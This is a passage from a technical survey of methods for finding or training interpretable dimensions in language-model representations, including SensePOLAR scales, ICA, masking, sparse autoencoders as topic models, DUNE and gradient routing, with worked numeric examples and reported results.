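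With BERT-base, this prediction was right for 65.0% of words. First rewriting each vector as a sparse combination of 3,000 learned vectors raised this to 69.5%. Logistic regression on the original 768 dimensions reached 74.0%, so predictions from the named axes were 4.5 to 9 percentage points less accurate. Logistic regression on the vectors' first 45 principal components reached only 57.5%.

The regression on the original vectors, which Ficsor and Berend describe as uninterpretable, also computes one score per category. Each score is a weighted sum of the original dimensions and is just as easy to name. The names also don't determine the axes very tightly, since another method that builds an axis for each of the same categories from the same BERT vectors produced axes whose correlation with Ficsor and Berend's averaged only 0.35. The experiment tested only whether one can read a category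 from its axis. Each new vector has 45 numbers in place of 768, so there is also no unique way to convert it back to a vector that the model could use.

### Scales between opposites

*SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) scores each word on scales between opposites, such as good and bad. The idea comes from the semantic differential, a 1950s psychology method in which people rate words on such scales. An earlier system, POLAR, did this for static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. SensePOLAR uses opposite senses instead of opposite words, so "right" meaning a direction and "right" meaning correct belong to different scales.

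The system takes 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, with example sentences for both senses. For each sense, it runs the examples through BERT and averages the word's vectors. It then subtracts one sense's average from its opposite's to get an axis for the pair. To score a word in context, the system looks for the combination of axes that adds up to the word's vector.

Suppose the vectors had two dimensions, with good at (1, 1), bad at (0, 1), soft at (0.6, 0.9) and hard at (0, 0.1). The good–bad axis is (1, 0) and the soft–hard axis is (0.6, 0.8). If "pillow" has the vector (1.6, 0.8) in some sentence, its scores are 1 for good and 1 for soft, because

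1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

Here two axes describe two dimensions, so each vector has only one set of scores. SensePOLAR has 1,763 axes for BERT's 768 dimensions, so many sets of scores give the same vector, and it uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Adding a third axis to the example, clean–dirty at (0, 1), changes the scores of "pillow" to 1.12 for good, 0.8 for soft and 0.16 for clean, although its vector hasn't changed. With more axes than dimensions, the scores also can't all vary independently. In the three-axis example, moving the vector one unit along the soft axis and rescoring it raises soft by only 0.5, and also raises good by 0.3 and clean by 0.4.

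Engler and colleagues measured how much the new coordinates reduced accuracy. When a support vector machine sorted newsgroup posts by topic, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.5% for baseball against hockey, from 89.1% to 84.8% for Christianity against atheism, and from 77.0% to 75.0% for IBM against Apple. With a small neural network, accuracy on the religion task rose slightly. On nine standard language-understanding tasks, the losses were mostly under two points, though the score on a sentence-similarity test fell from 89.0 to 84.2. These small losses are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about individual dimensions, since each classifier could recombine all 1,763 scores.

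A survey tested the scales themselves. For each word, three people saw its five highest-scoring scales mixed with five random low-scoring ones, and picked the five that best described the word. Their picks included the top-ranked scale 88% of the time, against 50% by chance. Some scores were odd, though, such as "doctor" leaning strongly towards guilty on the innocent–guilty scale. Engler and colleagues suspect this is because guilty doctors make better stories than innocent ones. A word's score can therefore reflect the contexts it appears in rather than its meaning.

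In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) changed scores on axes similar to SensePOLAR's to see how two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, would respond. SensePOLAR's own evaluation didn't include this test. They built 32 axes, each from ten pairs of antonyms, and measured where 360 words fell on them. The positions correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans, at above 0.8 for the best axes and above 0.3 for the worst.

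They then asked the model whether it associated a word such as "piano" more with one end of an axis or the other, for example soft or hard. While the model read the question, they pushed the vectors for "piano" along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, by a third of each vector's length. The answers about softness shifted too, and the shift was larger when the two axes had a higher cosine similarity. In the example above, the good and soft axes have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so moving "pillow" one unit towards soft also moves it 0.6 units towards good, from 1.6 to 2.2.

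The spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect on the intended scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer, not that its axes are more separate. Such overlaps are common. Three directions accounted for over 45% of the variation among the 32 axes in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with 9% if the axes had been at right angles. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) had already found similar overlap and spillover in the context-free embeddings at the models' input.

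Human ratings of the scales are correlated in much the same way, since people tend to find soft things pleasant, so the model may have learned the association correctly. The association is still a problem for someone who wants to change one quality alone. In the two-dimensional example, this is easily fixed by pushing along (0, 0.8), the part of the soft axis at right angles to good. But each further quality that must stay fixed removes more of the axis, and little of it may remain if the scales overlap strongly.

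### Finding the axes from statistics

Instead of naming the axes, one can find them from the distribution of the vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions of greatest variation, which gives uncorrelated dimensions. But a direction of great variation may not have a single meaning. And once the dimensions are scaled to equal variance, every rotation of them is also uncorrelated, so PCA cannot distinguish between rotations.

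Independent component analysis (ICA) selects one of these rotations by assuming that the data are mixtures of independent sources. By the central limit theorem, such mixtures tend to have distributions closer to a bell curve than the sources themselves, so ICA rotates the whitened vectors until the distribution of each coordinate is as unlike a bell curve as possible.

For example, suppose 5% of texts are about sport and, independently, 5% are in dialogue. Each property is a number that is usually low and occasionally high, with a kurtosis of about 18, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Suppose both are scaled to a variance of 1 and mixed by the 45-degree rotation used earlier for topic and sentiment. The two mixtures are still uncorrelated, so PCA can't distinguish them from the originals, but their kurtosis is only about 10.5. Rotating them to maximize kurtosis recovers sport and dialogue,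 though not their order or sign. If both sources had followed bell curves, the kurtosis would have been 3 at every angle, and ICA could not have identified the right rotation. A variational autoencoder with a Gaussian prior has the same problem.

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA mainly to static embeddings. Many of the resulting axes had an obvious theme, such as cars, food or Italy, and a few axes were enough to describe a word. For example, "Ferrari" was high on the cars and Italy axes. To measure coherence, they took the top five words on each axis, added an unrelated word, and scored how far it stood apart from the others. ICA scored 1.57 and PCA scored 1.13.

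They also ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages and found many of the same axes in each, including first names, plants, meals, and ships and the sea. When they used the axes to translate English words into other languages, the first choice was correct 43% of the time on one dataset and 19% on another. PCA scored about 2% and 1%, and the best method trained on translation pairs scored 79% and 85%. Randomly rotating and stretching the embeddings beforehand hardly affected ICA. Its axes must therefore come from the shape of the data rather than the original coordinates, which is useful for transformers because their original axes are arbitrary.

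The axes of BERT's contextual representations also matched those of a static embedding well. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) extends the comparison to five models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia. It reports over 100 ICA axes whose meanings are shared across the models, but no such agreement for PCA axes.

### ICA on current language models

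ICA is hard to run on the hidden states of larger models, partly because a few vectors are extremely long. With a million hidden states from GPT-2 Small, a standard version found stable axes in only 2 of the 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by scaling every vector to the same length and accepting a layer once 95% of its components were stable. In the other two layers, they looked for fewer components.

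They then drew 50 random components from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Annotators confidently labelled 127 of the 150 after testing each label on new sentences that should or shouldn't activate the component. A second expert fully supported 121 of those labels and partly supported the other six.

Some components are close to topics. One in GPT-2 responds to talk about video games, and others respond to cryptography or the language of clinical studies. The video game component scored 21.5 at a word in a sentence of advice about fighting a dragon, and 0.2 in a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner. But more than half of the labelled components respond mainly to particular words or short phrases. Components with higher kurtosis also tended to need less of the preceding text to become active. A method that looks for extreme distributions may therefore favour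 narrow patterns over the topic of a whole text.

GPT-2 combines several such components to represent "bank" in "sitting on the grassy bank". The strongest ones in the various layers concerned water, places, sitting and body movement, and some layers also contained a financial component. No single river-bank component was active. Turning up any one of the active components would change only part of the meaning.

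ICA also has two built-in limits as a way to find single-concept dimensions. It can't find more components than the vector has dimensions, whereas sparse autoencoders can because they learn a larger dictionary. The positive and negative sides of a component can also have unrelated meanings, so annotators had to label them separately.

*Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) proposes using ICA to get features that one can interpret and manipulate independently. But statistical independence in the data doesn't ensure that later layers use the components separately. Liu and Han come closer to testing this, with a benchmark that removes a few components and checks whether probes for the intended concept get worse while probes for other concepts don't. ICA did better than publicly released sparse autoencoders when a small or moderate number of components were removed.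 This is evidence of selective editing, but the benchmark only probes the edited vectors and doesn't test how the edits change the text that the model writes. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by contrast, learns a rotation directly from the effects of interventions on the output.

### Masks that select parts of BERT

If some parts of a network already specialise, selecting them may be enough to disentangle its representations. In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) kept BERT's weights fixed and learned two masks of zeros and ones for its last six layers, one for each of two factors, such as sentiment and genre. The masks switch off individual weights in one version and hidden units in the other. Running a text through BERT once with each mask gives a separate vector for each factor.

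The training examples come in threes, such as a positive drama review, a positive horror review, and a negative drama review. The sentiment mask has to place the first review closer to the second than to the third by a set margin, and the genre mask has to do the reverse. Another term penalizes overlap between the parts the two masks keep. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so training adjusts a continuous score behind each entry, applies a threshold to get the mask, and ignores the threshold when computing the gradient.

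Of the training reviews, 85% were either positive and about a drama or negative and about a horror film. The test reviews had no such correlation. A second experiment used the same setup with the toxicity of tweets and the self-reported race of their authors, which stood in for dialect. The table gives the accuracy of predicting the intended factor and of recovering the unwanted one with a new probe. Guessing would score 50%.

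| | Sentiment | Genre (unwanted) | Toxicity | Race (unwanted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not retrained | 82.3 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 87.5 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.8 | 80.3 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Masked weights | 88.0 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Masked hidden units | 88.0 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |

The masks did not reduce accuracy on the intended factor, and they hid the unwanted one better than the alternatives in the table. But the separation was far from complete, because a probe could still identify the genre from the sentiment vector for 72% of reviews. Masking whole hidden units worked less well than masking weights, perhaps because a unit that carries both factors must be kept or dropped whole.

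To separate syntax from meaning, they paired each sentence with a paraphrase, made by translating it into Czech and back, and with a sentence that had the same structure but different content words. The resulting syntax vector was better than BERT's ordinary representation for predicting the shape of a sentence's parse tree, and worse for identifying which words the sentence contained. All these tests measure how well information can be read from the vectors. They don't show how changing a vector would affect generated text. Each factor also still occupies a whole vector, not a single dimension.

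*Breaking Down Word Semantics from Pre-trained Language Models through Layer-wise Dimension Selection* (Choi, 2023) applies masks directly to BERT's contextual representations. For each of the 12 layers, a mask keeps 128 of the 768 dimensions, chosen so that uses of a word in the same sense get similar vectors. The method then computes one similarity per layer and passes the 12 similarities to a small classifier, which decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

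On a collection of 20 ambiguous words, the usual approach of adding up the last four layers was right 74.3% of the time. Comparing the layers separately raised this to 76.8%, and selecting dimensions raised it to 80.2%. On a broader collection, the three figures were 75.8%, 76.4% and 78.1%. Discarding five-sixths of each layer helped, which suggests that many dimensions are noise for this purpose. But 128 dimensions from each of 12 layers make 1,536 numbers, twice as many as the baseline uses. The improvement was also marginal for the version of BERT that ignores capital letters. Choi's experiments also test only whether one can read a word's sense from its embeddings.

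### Splitting word vectors into six parts

Selecting original dimensions works only to the extent that the factors happen to align with them. A model called DCSRM first rotates the vectors, then divides up the new dimensions. In *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to split word vectors from Llama and other models into parts for vision, action, social meaning, emotion, time and space, plus a remainder. They had ratings of 17,940 Chinese words on these six properties, each averaged over 30 people.

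The model learns a matrix that is close to a rotation, so distances between words stay nearly the same. For each new dimension and each property, it also learns how much noise it can add to the dimension and still predict the property. The dimensions that tolerate little noise form the property's sub-embedding. One term in the training objective pushes the model to use each dimension for a single property.

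With the best 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between people's ratings of a property and predictions from its matching sub-embedding averaged 0.83. When a sub-embedding was used to predict the other five properties, the average was 0.15. The transformed vectors as a whole predicted the ratings about as well as the originals, so the rotation lost little information. Separating the properties required the term that assigns each dimension to one property. When the researchers removed it from a Llama 3 model, both averages were 0.83, meaning that every sub-embedding predicted every property.

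Each part still has several dimensions, so the researchers applied PCA within each part and asked language models to label the resulting dimensions from their highest-scoring words. Emotion split into overall intensity, negative feeling and positive feeling, and social meaning split into conflict and cooperation. Some overlap remained, since the vision part's dimension for moving things also carried information about action. Each word's vector was an average over up to 1,000 sentences, so the method separates a word's general properties, not its properties in a particular context.

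Finally, they compared the sub-embeddings with brain scans of 12 people who each listened to about five hours of stories in Chinese. A regression predicted activity at each point in the brain from the words in the stories. The sub-embeddings for emotion and time predicted activity in more of the brain than the human ratings did, while those for vision and action predicted it in less. This may be because the language models learned only from text. The scans provide evidence, independent of the ratings, that the sub-embeddings correspond to something in how people process language. The scans can't show whether changing one sub-embedding would change the language model's output, and the study didn't test this.

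## Sparse autoencoders and their latents as topics

If a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, no change of basis can give every feature its own axis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by rewriting each vector as a code several times longer, with nearly every entry zero for any given token.

### Encoder, dictionary and penalty

Researchers train an SAE on the vectors that a language model computes at one layer. The encoder turns a vector x into a list of latents z, and the decoder turns the latents into an approximation x̂ of the original:

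z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is a dictionary vector, so x̂ is the offset c plus a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, with the latents as weights. The language model stays as it is, while training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most latents to exactly zero. Penalising the number of active latents would match the aim more closely, but a count doesn't change smoothly, so gradient descent can't use it directly. Penalising total activation also makes active latents too small. If x is exactly one dictionary vector of length 1, the loss is ½(1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the latent settles at 0.9 instead of 1.

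Several variants avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each vector. BatchTopK applies the same limit to the average over a batch, so some vectors can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

### Three topics in two dimensions

In the earlier example of superposition, sport, cooking and politics share two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The longer code of an SAE can give each topic its own latent if the SAE uses these directions as both its dictionary vectors and the rows of E, with no offsets. As before, the ReLU removes the negative readings, so a text about cooking activates only the cooking latent, at 1, and the decoder restores the text's vector exactly.

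Sparsity also determines the directions of the dictionary vectors, which the Gaussian prior of a variational autoencoder could not do. If we rotate all three vectors by 30 degrees, they can still reconstruct every text, but a text about sport alone needs two latents, at 1.15 and 0.58, instead of one at 1. The penalty for that text rises from λ to 1.73λ, so training would rotate the vectors back.

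This works only if few topics occur together. For a text about both sport and cooking, setting both latents to 1 would reconstruct the vector perfectly, but interference halves both values, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. The encoder can't search for the best combination because it is only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Matching-pursuit SAEs come closer by choosing latents one at a time and subtracting each one's contribution from the vector before choosing the next.

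### Labels, steering and the first results

The common way to label a latent, as described in *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025), is to run the SAE over a large text collection, find the tokens where the latent is highest, and give them with their surrounding words to a language model, which writes a short description. Such a label can mislead in the same way as the labels for BERT's dimensions.

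To raise or lower a latent, one adds a multiple of its dictionary vector to the embedding or subtracts it. Making only this change preserves the part of the embedding that the SAE failed to reconstruct. But because dictionary vectors overlap, changing one latent can also change the values the encoder computes for others. In the three-topic example, adding the sport vector to a text about cooking unintentionally lowers the cooking latent from 1 to 0.5.

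The first widely noticed results came in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer and found latents for Arabic script and DNA sequences, among many others. Raising the Arabic latent made the model write Arabic. Cunningham and colleagues reported the same year that SAE latents in small language models were easier to interpret than the directions found by other methods. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied SAEs with up to 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. These selected examples showed that latents could control the output, but the researchers did not measure what else had changed.

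### The SAE objective as a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, propose another way to understand latents. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which draws a topic for each word of a text and then draws the word from that topic. Their continuous topic model replaces the words with small vectors and generates an embedding of a whole text as follows:

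1. Draw the text's topic proportions θ.
2. Draw the number of contributions.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic from θ, a direction close to that topic's average direction, and a positive strength. Multiply the direction by the strength.
4. Add up the contributions and a little Gaussian noise.

To get from this model to an SAE, they assume that a text has very many contributions, each very small, so that the total stays finite. They also assume that every contribution to a topic points in exactly the same direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. Let s be the overall strength of all contributions, and let a = sθ, so that a_k is the amount of topic k. With an exponential prior on s and a uniform prior on θ, the most probable explanation of an embedding x (the maximum a posteriori estimate) minimises

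‖x − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β Σ a_k

where the columns of W are the topic directions, σ² is the variance of the noise, and β comes from the distribution of strengths. This is the SAE loss, up to a constant factor, with W as the dictionary and a as the latents. The penalty on total activation, which looked like a convenient substitute for a count, turns out to be the logarithm of a prior.

The derivation is inconsistent about κ, the parameter that sets the expected total strength. It treats κ as large to identify the realised topic weights with θ, then sets κ to 1 to obtain the penalty. The link between the two models doesn't depend on this inconsistency, because the same penalty follows from setting κ to the number of topics, which makes the entries of a independent exponential variables, and maximising over a directly. The link is weaker for TopK SAEs, where the prior is replaced by a fixed limit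 on the number of active topics that someone has to choose.

### SAE-TM

Girrbach and Akata turn this idea into a working topic model, SAE-TM, in three steps. They first train an SAE on embeddings of texts. Next, they give each latent a distribution over words. If θ_k is latent k's share of a text's total activation, the model predicts the words of the text by

P(w) = 0.3 P₀(w) + 0.7 Σ_k θ_k B_k(w)

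where P₀ is the general frequency of each word and B_k is the word distribution of latent k. Training adjusts B to make the actual words as probable as possible, and P₀ accounts for common words so that the latents don't have to. Finally, they represent each latent by the average embedding of its most probable words, cluster the latents, and merge each cluster into a topic. Changing the number of topics means repeating only the last step.

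SAE-TM was compared with eight neural topic models on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. In a test of coherence, a language model was given five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and had to pick out the word that didn't belong. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the language model succeeded 54% of the time for SAE-TM and 45% for the best competitor. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. SAE-TM also had the highest ratings for how well a topic's words belong together.

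SAE-TM produced fairly diverse topics. It ranked second throughout on the average distance between the words of different topics, and fourth or fifth of the nine models on the share of top words that are unique to one topic.

A test of relevance gave weaker results. The judge saw a text and a topic that was active in it according to SAE-TM, and agreed that the topic was relevant only 38% of the time, compared with 29% for the best competitor. An auditor who relied on these topics to say what a text is about would therefore often disagree with a reader. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that activation strength doesn't always match a topic's importance, and that the latents may pick up sentiment, length and style, which embeddings also contain.

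Each topic in this system also combines many dimensions rather than one. The SAEs in the comparison had 3,072 latents, so each of 50 topics merges about 60 of them on average.

### Steering with topics built from latents

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are "thematic components rather than steerable directions". Their derivation doesn't establish that latents aren't steerable. It describes only how embeddings are distributed, not how they affect a model's output, so later layers could either use a topic direction or ignore it. The topic-model comparisons don't test steerability either, because the embedding models they use don't write text.

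Some latents clearly do steer a model's output. Arad and colleagues, for example, used one to make Gemma 2 write about hair. Zheng and colleagues provide broader evidence with topics made from many latents. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B. They had a language model remove latents for grammar and other matters unrelated to topic, then counted how often each remaining latent exceeded the 80th percentile of its usual nonzero activations in each text. They then ran three standard topic models on these counts instead of word counts, so each topic was a weighted list of latents.

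The resulting topics can capture themes that word lists miss. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, ordinary LDA found religion and some broad poetic themes, while LDA on latents found religion, race and cultural identity, and historical and civic concepts. Across eight datasets, a language model judged the latent-based topics more descriptive of a text than their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. Rankings by 68 human participants on two of the datasets largely agreed with the model's judgments. The main exception was summaries of US congressional bills, where precise keywords often did better than the latents' descriptions.

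To steer towards a topic, Zheng and colleagues add up its dictionary vectors, weighted by their importance in the topic, and scale the sum to length 1. They then replace the component of the model's vector along this direction with one of a chosen strength. Given the opening "A text about", the model generated text about local customs at strength 10, a virus outbreak at 20, the NBA draft at 30 and a college basketball player at 50.

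A judge then compared texts steered at several strengths with an equal number of unsteered texts, and picked the one that best fitted the topic. With LDA topics, it chose a steered text between 84% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. In 80% of these cases, the chosen text had been steered at a strength of 30 or more. Fluency fell modestly at a strength of 30, where perplexity rose from about 6.2 to between 7.5 and 8.9, but at 50 perplexity reached 11 to 20.

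They also built steering vectors from only the top 1, 5 or 10 latents of each topic and measured how much steering raised the probability of texts on that topic relative to other texts. The full set of latents worked best. This supports a weaker version of Girrbach and Akata's view, namely that a single latent is usually only part of a topic. The experiments measured relevance and fluency, but not whether steering towards sport also changes tone or genre.

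### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits, and base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

The loss explains why this happens. Suppose texts about football have the vector (1, 0.3) and texts about tennis (1, −0.3). A single sport latent along (1, 0) leaves an error of 0.3 in both. If the dictionary has room for a football latent and a tennis latent, the error disappears, and each text still needs only one active latent. Someone who wants to remove the topic of sport must then find and suppress every sport-related latent, and the number of these depends on the size of the dictionary.

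Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), where they looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. One latent activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a latent specific to that word encoded its first letter instead.

The same thing can happen to topics. Suppose sport is (1, 0) and football adds (0, 1), so that a football text has the vector (1, 1). If a sport latent and a football latent point along these two directions, both activate at 1 and the penalty is 2λ. If the football latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct the text alone with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the sport latent does not activate on football texts. An auditor who checked only a few tennis and cricket reports would conclude that the latent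 detects sport, even though it misses every football text.

Both problems arise from the sparsity that makes latents interpretable, so better optimisation won't remove them. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries in which the smallest must reconstruct the vector on its own, so training favours keeping general latents general.

### Reconstruction error and DUNE

An SAE also loses part of every vector. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, measured this loss for a layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. Published SAEs explained 78% to 88% of the variance, and SAEs they trained themselves explained 94% to 96%. The missing part can affect a model's output. In a system that writes captions for images, they replaced the vectors at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions, without changing any latents. The new captions kept 80% of the objects in the original captions with one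 type of SAE and 92% to 95% with the other three, compared with 97% for the unmodified system.

Their own method, DUNE, avoids this error by splitting each unit of a layer into subunits that add up to the original. It finds the inputs that activate a unit most, then measures how much each unit in the previous layer contributed by multiplying its activity by its weight. It clusters these contributions and divides the incoming weights among the clusters. Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 1 and 1 from three earlier units, where the first matters for pictures of dogs, the second for violins, and the third for both. One subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the other gets (0, 1, 0.5). The subunits' values always sum to the original unit's value before any non-linear function, so the network behaves exactly as before.

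On DINOv2, an image model, DUNE's subunits scored higher than any of the SAEs' latents on two measures of coherence. Image classification accuracy stayed at 84.3% with DUNE, while most SAEs lowered it by one to seven percentage points.

The results on language were mixed. In Gemma, Bağcı and colleagues split the outputs of a feed-forward block, which are in the basis of the residual stream. They scored how well a written description of a unit predicts when it is active. DUNE scored 75.9, compared with 62.1 for the original dimensions and 80.7 for the best SAE. In another test, a judge had to find the odd one out among five passages, four of which activate the same unit. The judge succeeded 20.8% of the time with DUNE, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and 29.1% with the best SAE. DUNE improved a great deal when only strong activations counted, because its subunits are rarely exactly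 zero and their weak responses make them harder to interpret.

One dimension in Gemma responded to both web styling and conversational prose. DUNE split it into 24 subunits, including ones for font settings, dates in system logs, and discussions of the Middle East. The Middle East subunit is close to a topic, but because DUNE splits each dimension separately, other dimensions may contain subunits for the same topic.

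Bağcı and colleagues tested control and isolation on image captions by trying to remove one object, such as a cake, and checking whether the others remained. With DUNE, setting the relevant subunits to zero removed the object from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects. The best SAE setting removed it from 53% and kept 60%. DUNE's advantage is modest, and it still lost a third of the objects that should have stayed.

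### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same vectors from Llama 3 8B, starting from different random weights, and found that only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs. If latents were the model's true features, the runs should have found the same ones.

Bağcı and colleagues compared several designs on DINOv2. For each design, they matched the dictionary vectors of two training runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs scored 0.81, BatchTopK 0.59 and Matryoshka 0.51. Archetypal SAEs, which are designed to be stable, scored 0.87, and DUNE scored 0.92. The original design with a penalty and the JumpReLU design scored 0.13, about what random directions would score. Those two also had the least coherent latents, so the researchers may have trained them badly. Bad training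 is a less likely explanation for the other differences, which mean that a label for latent 412 applies to one training run and that the latent may have no counterpart in the next.

Stability doesn't prove that the latents are right, either. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, and these often mix several concepts.

### When sparsity identifies the true concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, study when a sparse code is guaranteed to recover the true concepts, apart from their order and scale. They note that ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee without further assumptions. Their alternative applies sparsity to the difference between two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ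 in only three, and the method needs no labels for which concepts changed.

Sparse shift autoencoders are based on the assumption that the model's vector is a linear function of the concepts, x = Ac. The difference between two vectors is then A times the difference in concepts, so every concept that stays the same cancels out. The autoencoder encodes and decodes these differences under a limit on the average number of active latents.

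The proof first shows that, without the limit, perfect reconstruction determines the concept changes only up to an invertible linear mixture, so topic and sentiment could still be rotated into each other. It then shows that setting the limit to the true average number of changed concepts rules out every mixture, because any mixing increases the average number of active latents. For example, changing only the topic alters both stored numbers in the rotated pair from the first section, but only one in the separated pair.

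The guarantee requires the concepts that vary within pairs to have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. It therefore doesn't cover the case of three topics in two dimensions, unless one of the topics never changes within a pair. It also requires knowing how many concepts change on average, which is rarely possible with real text. Joshi and colleagues report good recovery of concepts on several language datasets, in many cases better than with SAEs, so the method may tolerate some departure from these conditions.

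The last condition is that, for any two concepts, some pairs of texts change one but not the other. The concepts may be correlated, and a pair may change all of them but one. But if topic and sentiment always changed together, the separated and the rotated code would both have two active latents for every such change, and sparsity couldn't distinguish them.

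## Training one chosen dimension to carry one concept

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search a trained model for dimensions that match concepts. They can also choose a dimension before training and train the model to represent a concept there. Hu and colleagues did this when they reserved one entry of a text autoencoder's code for sentiment. Doing the same in a transformer requires changing how it is trained, because ordinary training barely favors one axis of the residual stream over another when the model learns a concept.

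### Masking the backward pass

Neural networks learn by backpropagation. After the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, the training program works backwards from the loss L. For each number v inside the network, it calculates how much the loss would change if v changed. This derivative is a sum over all the numbers u that the network computes directly from v:

∂L/∂v = Σ_u (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

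Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each term by a mask α, which can differ from one training example to the next:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ_u α_(v,u) (∂̃L/∂̃u)(∂u/∂v)

The tildes mark derivatives that the masks have altered. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If an α is 0, no gradient from that example passes along that connection. The masks don't change the forward pass, so every part of the network still contributes to every prediction.

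In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, one line applies a mask to a layer's output:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the output, and `act.detach()` has the same values but counts as a constant in the backward pass. The two terms always add up to `act`, but derivatives pass only through the first. Suppose the output is (2, 5), the derivatives arriving from later layers are (−0.4, 0.3), and the mask is (1, 0). The forward pass gives (2, 0) + (0, 5) = (2, 5). The derivatives passed back are (−0.4, 0), so within this layer only the weights that produce the first entry change.

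This also avoids the rotation argument. A mask that lets derivatives through only one entry singles out an axis, so rotating the model would change what it learns.

### Splitting an image code in two

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The encoder turns each image into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of this code and digits 5 to 9 to the other, and penalized large values and correlation between the halves.

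To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the half reserved for 5 to 9, without letting it influence the encoder. If that half contained information about the other digits, the decoder could learn to use it. These were its average errors per pixel:

| Training of the autoencoder | Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
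| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With routing and penalties together, the decoder drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Routing alone didn't produce a useful split, because the half reserved for 5 to 9 then worked poorly for those digits too. The penalties matter because a code learned for some digits tends to work for the others. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9 reconstructed 0 to 4 equally well, presumably because all digits are made of similar strokes.

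Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural" and found it less striking with other settings. When they split an image classifier's representation in the same way, its accuracy fell significantly. Separating things that share features can therefore reduce accuracy. This may also be a problem for topics, since texts about football and tennis have much in common.

### One number for California

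For language, they trained a transformer with 20 layers and 303 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the derivatives in layers 6 to 18 for every entry of the residual stream except entry 0. They trained normally at all other positions.

After training, they used cosine similarity to compare each token's column in the unembedding matrix with the axis of entry 0. The ten closest tokens were "California" with and without a space before it, "Californ", "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona", "Sacramento" and "Los". The mask fixes the axis but not its sign, and all ten tokens have a negative value in entry 0, so lowering entry 0 makes them more likely.

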